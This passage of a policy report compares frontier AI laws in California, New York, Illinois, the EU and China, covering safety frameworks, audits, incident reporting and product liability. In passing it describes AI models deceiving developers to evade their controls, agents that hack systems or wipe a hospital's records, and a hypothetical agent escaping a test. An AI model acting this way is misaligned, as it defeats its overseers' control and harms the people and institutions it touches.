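After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers would choose and disclose their own precautions and other people would have the means to check. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026.

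SB 53 places its main duties on large frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model poses a catastrophic risk, what they do about the risk, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect the model from theft. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. Smaller frontier developers only have to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses.

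None of this sets a minimum level of safety. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

Some risks arise before release, when a company's own staff use a model to write code or run experiments. California therefore requires large developers to send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the Cal OES web page where developers file them.

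Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if someone is hurt or killed. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

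A violation can cost up to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue and much less for the biggest companies. The developer in the earlier worked example would not spend $50 million on extra testing to avoid a single such penalty. The embarrassment of being caught breaking a public promise is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

SB 53 contains no audit duty and no counterpart to SB 1047's claim for damages. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that earlier drafts would have let the attorney general update the law's definitions by issuing rules. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature, which would have to pass another law if, for example,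 the definition of an incident proved too narrow.

Even the reduced bill had opponents, including two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main state bills after SB 1047, in California, New York and Michigan, also focused more on transparency and less on liability.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The version it passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An earlier version also required a yearly independent audit.

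Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to model it more closely on California's law. The amended act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, omits the earlier ban on unsafe releases and the audit requirement. It caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter requirement than California's.

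New York also created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Large frontier developers must register with the office, name contacts and pay for its work. The office will publish yearly reports and can issue rules under the act, but it cannot license models. It may matter more than the penalties, because a permanent staff with its own funding can learn to tell a good safety framework from an empty one and can adjust some details without waiting for the legislature.

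### The Illinois audit, step by step

Illinois revived the audit requirement when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. It is the only US state that requires frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act as the third state law built on the same template, with nearly the same definitions and thresholds as the other two.

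The audit requirement applies to any developer that exceeds both 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the first threshold, and the revenue of affiliated companies counts toward the second. A startup with a dangerous model and $400 million in revenue would not need an audit, but it would still have to report incidents. A business that only uses someone else's model has no duties under the act.

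The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. The developer also chooses the auditor, and the act doesn't stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year.

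The auditor then checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks. This includes whether the developer published a framework that covers every required topic, published a risk summary with each new model and, most importantly, kept the commitments in its framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority.

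The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model, but they will make it harder to recheck the evidence later.

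In the report, the auditor states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and recommends ways to improve compliance. The lead auditor signs it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as it safely can. Even if the two authorities request the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

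A developer that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A bad audit result carries no penalty in itself. But a developer that breaks its own framework commits a separate violation with the same maximum penalties, so an auditor's finding could lead the attorney general to sue.

Suppose a developer's framework promises three weeks of testing by outside biologists before any release, but the company gives them only four days because it is rushing to match a competitor. The auditor should report a material deviation, and the state could seek a penalty. If the framework had promised only four days, the developer would have complied, even if every biologist it hired considered four days far too short.

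Auditors in Illinois test whether a developer follows its safety plan, not whether the plan is adequate. SB 1047 would also have had auditors check compliance with one section of the law, but that section included a general duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe, which the Illinois section lacks. A developer can also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

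The audit is still worth having because, without it, outsiders would be unlikely to discover that the testing took four days unless an employee told them. It also helps companies that keep their promises, since a competitor can no longer make the same promises and quietly ignore them. But developers may respond by promising less, or by wording their promises so vaguely that nobody can break them, which is also a risk with the states' deception suits against OpenAI. It is also unclear whether enough qualified auditors exist.

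Large developers will have to register before the audits begin. From January 1, 2027, the act forbids them to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement about their ownership and contacts. Developers that fail to file can be penalized $1,000 a day. The agency will publish a list of the companies that have filed.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
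|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
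| State could seek damages for harm | Yes | No | No | No |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026 with rules abroad, finds that the heaviest approaches failed and moderate ones passed. Illinois's audit requirement fits that pattern only loosely, because it passed despite being heavier than anything in California or New York. It may have passed because it lets developers decide what their safety plans contain.

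### Penalties for the state, but no new claim for victims

In each state, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of these safety duties. The Illinois act explicitly states that it creates no private right of action. California makes a limited exception for employees, who can sue if their company retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

If a frontier model's agent wiped a hospital's records in Chicago after the developer skipped a test that its own framework required, the attorney general could win $1 million, which would go into a state fund. The hospital would have to sue for negligence or on some other existing ground to recover its own losses. The laws also define catastrophic risk so narrowly that frameworks need not address the risk of a death like Sewell Setzer's.

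The three enacted laws do not take away victims' existing remedies. The Illinois General Assembly specified that its act's duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies. Lawmakers have proposed making compliance a shield against lawsuits in other bills, including California's SB 813 and Illinois's SB 3444, but none of the three enacted laws does so, and a developer that passes its audit can still lose a negligence case.

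The documents could affect such a case indirectly. A published framework shows which risks a developer had foreseen, and an audit report may show that the developer ignored them. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in litigation and suggests they review the role of legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers out of court. A developer with a clean report would presumably cite it as a sign of reasonable care. Courts often treat the breach of a safety law as some evidence of negligence, but nobody has yet tested whether they would do the same when a developer breaks a rule it wrote itself.

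### California's rules on companion chatbots and autonomous AI

Newsom signed two other laws in October 2025 that deal more directly with harm from AI systems. Both took effect on January 1, 2026, and apply regardless of a model's size.

SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which give humanlike answers and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. It excludes certain voice assistants, certain video game characters, and bots that only provide customer service. The company that offers the chatbot must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. It must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis service, and it must publish that procedure.

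If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user or suggesting sexual conduct. From July 2027, companies must report to the state each year how many crisis referrals they made.

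Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees, and can ask a judge to order the company to comply. The law combines required precautions with a private right to sue, which the frontier laws do not include. A parent in Megan Garcia's position could base a claim on a missing crisis procedure without having to persuade a court that an app is a product. She would still have to prove that the missing procedure caused the injury. The rules for minors apply only when the company knows a user's age, so they may not protect minors on services that don't ask.

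Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have banned some companion chatbots for minors. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that he thought it "imperative that adolescents learn how to safely interact with AI systems".

AB 316 removes a defense rather than imposing a duty. When a plaintiff claims that an AI system caused harm, a defendant who developed, modified or used the system can't argue that it caused the harm autonomously. If a coding agent wipes the records of a hospital in Los Angeles, its developer can't argue in its defense that the agent made the decision on its own.

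The developer can still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the agent's behavior, or that the hospital was partly to blame, so AB 316 falls far short of strict liability. Its immediate effect is probably small, because there is little sign that courts would have accepted the defense it bars. But as agents work for longer without instructions, defendants will be more tempted to blame them, and many will likely recast the barred defense as a claim that the agent's behavior was unforeseeable. Judges will have to decide how far AB 316 permits that.

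### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months. The fullest study of how to apply it is *Trust but Verify* (2026), which Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The study presents the law as an answer to a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may lock in ineffective rules, but if they wait, they may leave society exposed. SB 53 is supposed to produce the evidence needed to write better rules later.

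The study calls the law a "critical first step", but says that California must strengthen outside evaluation of AI and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also recommends that the state prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research. Some basic questions remain open, such as how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Several contributors now have a stake in the answers. Since working on the study, one writer has joined the state office that receives the reports, another has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

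The public cannot yet judge how well incident reporting works. The statute, available on the legal database Counsel Stack, exempts the reports from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first summary of them in 2027. Johnson (2025) notes in CalMatters that the summary will be anonymized, so readers will not learn which models were involved.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-known incident of the year, "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair description of the text, but the law was intended to gather evidence, and it did not require a report on the year's most informative accident. OpenAI itself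 disclosed the hack and chose which outside investigators to admit.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." Her remark doesn't show that companies are breaking the law. If the office had received no reports at all, legislators could not easily tell whether there had been no incidents, the reporting threshold was too high or companies had failed to report incidents.

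In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach, against OpenAI over its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that the framework required safeguards at that level against deception and sabotage by the model itself, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but replied that the group had misread it, and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods.

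The dispute shows how hard it can be to enforce a company's own promises. If the framework is ambiguous, the attorney general has to prove what the company meant, and the company is the best witness to that. An Illinois auditor would face the same difficulty. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance. It would help if frameworks used terms precise enough to test, but SB 53 gives state officials no clear power to require this.

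Enforcement so far has mostly consisted of investigations and requests for information. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating the Hugging Face hack, but the state has apparently not yet won a penalty under SB 53. A coalition of attorneys general from several states has also demanded information from OpenAI. Most states have no frontier AI law, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that the coalition relied on older laws, including those on consumer protection and data privacy.

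The hack changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but in August it said that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

### Is transparency the right place to start?

John Bailey judges the three state laws favorably in *Regulating the Frontier*, published in October 2026 by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that generally supports free markets. He calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A law that prescribed particular safety tests in 2024 might well have required the wrong ones by 2026, whereas a duty to publish and follow a plan can stay in place while the plans improve.

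This is a good argument against writing technical details into a statute, but a less persuasive one against any minimum standard. SB 1047's duty of reasonable care would have adapted too, since what counts as reasonable changes with the technology. Its drawback was that developers could not be sure what a court would accept. Under the three enacted laws, developers avoid that uncertainty by setting their own standard, but the public bears the risk that they set it too low.

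Industry groups and their allies have objected even to the lighter laws. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that detailed transparency reports could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses and that compliance could be a heavy burden. The laws address much of the first concern by allowing redactions. The concern about compliance seems weak for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, especially since the main developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. It would be stronger if other states imposed their own formats and deadlines.

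Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) object on different grounds, arguing in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market and that states should police harmful uses within their borders. They work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, courts can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, and Perault and Ramaswamy think many state AI bills risk failing this test.

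A 2023 Supreme Court decision makes their argument harder to sustain. The Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although most of the affected farms were in other states. California also has a clear local interest in preventing a catastrophe that could kill its residents. But a safety framework applies to a model wherever people use it, so a state that regulates the framework in practice regulates models for the whole country.

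The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are based, which could make the rules of California, New York and Illinois a national standard unless Congress overrides them. A developer is unlikely to keep a separate safety framework for Illinois, so the first audit reports in 2028 should show how it tests the models it sells everywhere.

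## The European Union: model supervision and product liability

Like the American states, the European Union keeps safety duties and compensation in separate laws. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets out what developers must do to make their models safe, and public authorities enforce it. The revised Product Liability Directive, which will apply from December 9, 2026, covers compensation for people injured by defective products and treats software as a product.

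The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly in all 27 member states. A directive requires each government to pass a matching national law, so an injured person will sue under Croatian or German law, for example. The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, although they can complain to the authorities.

### Duties for the most capable models

*Article 53* of the AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model (a "provider" in EU law) to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Developers who release a model openly under a free license are exempt from the documentation requirements, unless the model poses "systemic risk".

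That category covers models about as capable as the most advanced ones. *Article 51*, from the same European Commission edition, presumes that a model belongs in it if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. A developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities do not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below the threshold, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

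These powers partly address Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection to compute thresholds, because the Commission could designate a small but capable model like o1-mini. But the Commission would first have to notice the model, and the act still doesn't cover dangers that come from the company rather than from any one model.

The developer of a model with systemic risk has to notify the Commission. It then has four further duties under *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

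- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft.

The AI Act's duty to reduce risks goes further than California's SB 53, because a developer that follows its plan fully could still break the law if the plan is weak. The AI Act is vague about how much reduction is enough, so developers face some of the uncertainty that critics disliked in SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

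CSIS points out that the EU's rules also cover more kinds of harm than the American frontier laws, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Illinois is stricter about outside checks, though, because the AI Act does not require third-party evaluations. The Act does not require a license either.

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Developers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

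### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, and a voluntary code fills in the details. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

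Developers that sign the safety chapter promise to write a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Office therefore sees more than California's officials do, but the public may see less than it does in California, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

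Signing the code gives a company a recognized way to show that it complies with the act. A company that doesn't sign must find another adequate way. But according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, codes of practice have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a developer complies. Official European standards would create that presumption, once they exist. Signatories can expect the Commission to focus on whether they follow the code, and it must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

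About 26 companies were among the first to sign, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. The Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complaining of "legal uncertainties" and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He has a point about outside evaluators, which the act doesn't explicitly require. But if Meta offers a model with systemic risk in Europe, it must still comply with Article 55, and it can't rely on the code to show the AI Office that it does.

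### The Commission's powers since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could not punish developers for breaching their duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, and fine the developer. If its evaluation raises serious and well-supported concern about a systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Under *Article 93*, it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request.

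A developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Article 101*, in the European Commission's edition). The €15 million limit is the higher one only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe €600 million, while California caps a first penalty at $1 million. Even with a one-in-ten chance of the maximum fine, the developer's expected loss would be €60 million, enough to justify the $50 million of extra testing in the earlier example.

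How seriously developers take that threat depends on how the Commission behaves. In its question-and-answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Talks suit a regulator that is still learning what good practice looks like, but outsiders can't tell whether the talks have made any model safer. The Commission is reportedly preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over hacks by their AI agents, which would test its powers in public.

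The July amendments made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In those cases, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. If a bank builds a chatbot on OpenAI's model, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. The amended act provides for "adequate resources" for the office but doesn't specify a budget or number of staff.

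### The postponed duties

EU legislators used the same amendments to delay the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up the necessary authorities. High-risk systems are AI systems for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts. The rules require their developers to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

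| Duty | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content so that software can detect it | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026, for systems on the market before August 2; otherwise unchanged |
| High-risk systems for sensitive purposes | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

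The delay may last longer for some systems than the table shows. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its developer significantly changes its design, unless it is meant for use by public authorities. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design to private employers for years. Still, the rules would be hard to enforce without standards or inspectors, and the same amendments added the ban on sexual deepfake tools.

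### How a product liability claim works

The EU has had strict liability for defective products since 1985, but lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. The revised directive settles the question by treating software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user installs it or accesses it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, although a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

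The claimant must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users, its cybersecurity, and its ability to keep learning after release, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), a review of national laws by the Austrian law firm Wolf Theiss. For example, an app for children must meet the expectations appropriate to children.

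A claimant can recover losses from death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm. She can also recover for damage to property, unless she used it only for work, and for the loss of data, unless she used it for professional purposes. The new rules no longer make her bear the first €500 of property damage.

Under the old directive, a maker could usually escape liability by showing that the defect did not exist when the product went on sale. That defense is less suited to software, which can change after it is sold. Under the new rules, a company remains responsible while it controls the software, so it can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a needed security update.

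Proof is usually the hardest part of a case against an AI company, because the company has the test results and the logs. Once the claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose what is necessary and proportionate, subject to protection for trade secrets. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a company may also have to organize the material so that the court can understand it. These disclosure rules will be a big change in countries where litigants have traditionally had little access to each other's files.

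The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the defect is established and typically causes that kind of harm, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.

A further presumption may matter most for AI. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, she needs to show only that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of science at the time, though countries may remove this defense in some circumstances and Finland will do without it.

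### Late national laws

The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. The original text read "after December 9", which has caused some confusion, but Reed Smith reports that a correction changed this to "after December 8". Older products remain under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update can bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

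This could matter a great deal for chatbots, which developers update constantly. Courts will have to decide which updates count. A small correction to ChatGPT probably would not, but replacing its underlying model with one that can act on a user's computer might well count, if the change creates dangers that the original risk assessment did not foresee.

When Reed Smith surveyed the member states around August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished their national laws. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament and hoped to adopt them in the fall. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. According to Wolf Theiss, Bulgaria's government had not sent its draft to parliament by late November. Januschewsky (2026) complained in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria had no government bill on December 4, five days before the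 deadline.

Victims can lose money if their country is late in putting the directive into national law, because until it does, they generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. In the meantime, a judge can only interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording permits. A victim might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay, but that would require another lawsuit. Bulgaria's draft law avoids part of the problem by applying to products sold from December 9 even if parliament passes it later.

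National laws will also differ somewhat. The directive generally forbids countries from being stricter or more lenient than its text, but Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumption for complex cases. Compensation for pain and suffering will still depend on national law.

### How breaking a safety rule helps prove a defect

Under the directive's presumption about mandatory safety rules, a breach of the AI Act can lead a court to presume that a product is defective. Suppose the AI Act requires a developer of AI for medical devices to test its accuracy, and the developer skips the tests. A patient whom the device misdiagnoses could use that breach to establish a defect, and the developer would have to prove that the device was safe. The breach could lead to both a fine and compensation, whereas victims in California or Illinois depend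 on a court to treat a broken safety plan as evidence of negligence.

The postponements therefore weaken liability as well as oversight. Until the high-risk duties apply, a claimant cannot cite a breach of them, but can still rely on other safety laws, such as the EU's rules on medical devices.

For general-purpose models, the connection is less certain. Article 55 deals with risks that can spread widely through society, so a developer would argue that it wasn't meant to protect one user from one bad answer. A claimant would have a better argument if her injury came from a danger that the developer should have found in its systemic risk assessment, such as a model's tendency to manipulate people. Breaking the Code of Practice probably wouldn't trigger the presumption by itself, because the code is voluntary.

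The AI Act can also help claimants in less direct ways. It requires developers to record how they tested a model and what they found, and a court can order them to disclose such documents. If the Commission has a model withdrawn for safety reasons, a court can consider the withdrawal when deciding whether the product was defective.

A developer that has met every AI Act duty can still be liable for a defective product, unless the law required the feature that made it defective. Liability can therefore lead developers to take precautions beyond those the Act requires, as in Shavell's model.

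### A claim over a chatbot in another company's app

Suppose Ana, who lives in Zagreb, downloads a medication app that a Croatian company launched in January 2027. The app's chatbot runs on a model from an American developer. When she asks how much of her blood thinner to take, the chatbot misplaces a decimal point and tells her to take ten times the right dose. She does, suffers internal bleeding and loses €20,000 in medical costs and wages.

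She would sue the app company first. It sold the app under its own name, so the law treats it as the manufacturer even though it did not train the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) draws the same conclusion about companies that sell AI agents under their own brand.

She could also sue the American developer as the maker of a defective component. Since the developer is outside the EU, she might prefer to sue its authorized representative in Europe. The AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and such a representative seems to fit the directive's definition. The app store would probably be liable only if it presented the app as its own or failed to tell her within a month who had supplied it.

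Ana needs her medical records, her conversation with the chatbot and some evidence that she followed the advice. A dose ten times too high may count as an obvious malfunction, in which case the court would presume a defect. Because an overdose of a blood thinner typically causes bleeding, the court would probably presume causation as well. If the companies disputed this, she could ask for their test results and the chatbot's instructions.

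The developer might reply that its documentation warned against using the model for doses, and that the fault lay in the app's design. A component maker can escape liability on that ground. The app company could say that its terms of use excluded medical advice, but a company cannot contract out of this liability. The maker of a medication app also has to expect questions about doses. If both companies are liable, Ana can collect the full €20,000 from either one and leave them to divide the cost between themselves. This protects her if the app company goes bankrupt, as Character Technologies did.

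Their best defense may be that the chatbot gave her information, which the directive's preamble excludes from its definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate health advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. A reader had followed the paper's advice to treat her pain with grated horseradish, and her skin reacted badly because the paper said to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

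Ana would answer that a newspaper only carries a writer's advice, whereas the app's software produced the error itself. Her view seems better, since a directive that covers AI systems would achieve little if it excluded all the text they generate. But no court has ruled on the question, and the dispute closely resembles the one over design and expression in *Garcia*.

### What the directive leaves out, and the abandoned AI Liability Directive

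If Ana had lost the same €20,000 because the chatbot gave her bad investment advice, the directive would not help her, because it does not cover pure economic loss. This is financial loss that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive also does not cover discrimination or breaches of privacy, so a woman whom a hiring tool rejects because of her sex must use other laws.

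Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive. If a coding agent wiped the records of a private hospital in Hamburg, the hospital could not claim, because it is a company and the data was used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract or prove fault under German law. A patient who received the wrong treatment because of the missing records might have a claim.

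In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped with some of these cases. It covered claims based on fault, including claims by businesses, and would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant had shown that a company broke a duty of care, a court could in some circumstances have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output. The claimant would still have had to prove fault, and national law would still have decided which losses they could recover.

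The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Member states and the European Parliament had made little progress on it, business groups considered it unnecessary alongside the revised product rules, and the Commission was trying to cut regulation. The stated reason concerned the proposal's chances of passing, so it does not show that the rules were unsound. Without the proposed rules, claimants whose losses fall outside the product rules face 27 sets of national law and usually have to work out for themselves how an opaque system caused the harm.

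Some members of the European Parliament now want to try again to pass AI liability rules, but the centrist parties disagree over them. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discussed the gaps with Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* in October 2026. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a little unfair, since the revised directive will treat an AI product that injures someone much like an exploding charger. New rules are easier to justify for losses the directive doesn't cover.

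Jahangir also asks who should pay when an AI agent causes harm during testing, before its developer has put it on the market. The directive covers only products that a company has placed on the market or put into service. If an unreleased agent escaped from a test and destroyed someone's family photographs, their owner would probably have to prove under national law that the developer had been careless.

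## China: filing before release and responsibility for content

In China, a company generally has to file a chatbot with the authorities before releasing it to the public, and it remains responsible for what the chatbot produces. China has no general AI law. The main rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies jointly issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15 that year.

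### Which services must file

The Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. A bank that uses a model only to sort its own files is therefore exempt, as is a developer still testing a model in-house.

Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", meaning services that could shape what people think or help them organize. A general-purpose chatbot open to the public plainly qualifies, while a tool that removes background noise from recordings probably does not.

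Suppose a company in Chengdu trains its own model and wants to sell a homework chatbot. It first tests the model against an official standard. It then sends the provincial internet regulator its assessment report, list of blocked keywords, test questions and rules for annotating training data. Provincial officials test the chatbot with their own questions and, if satisfied, pass the application to the CAC. Once the CAC accepts it, the company receives a filing number and can launch. If the company had built its chatbot on a model that another developer had already filed, it would only have to register with the provincial office.

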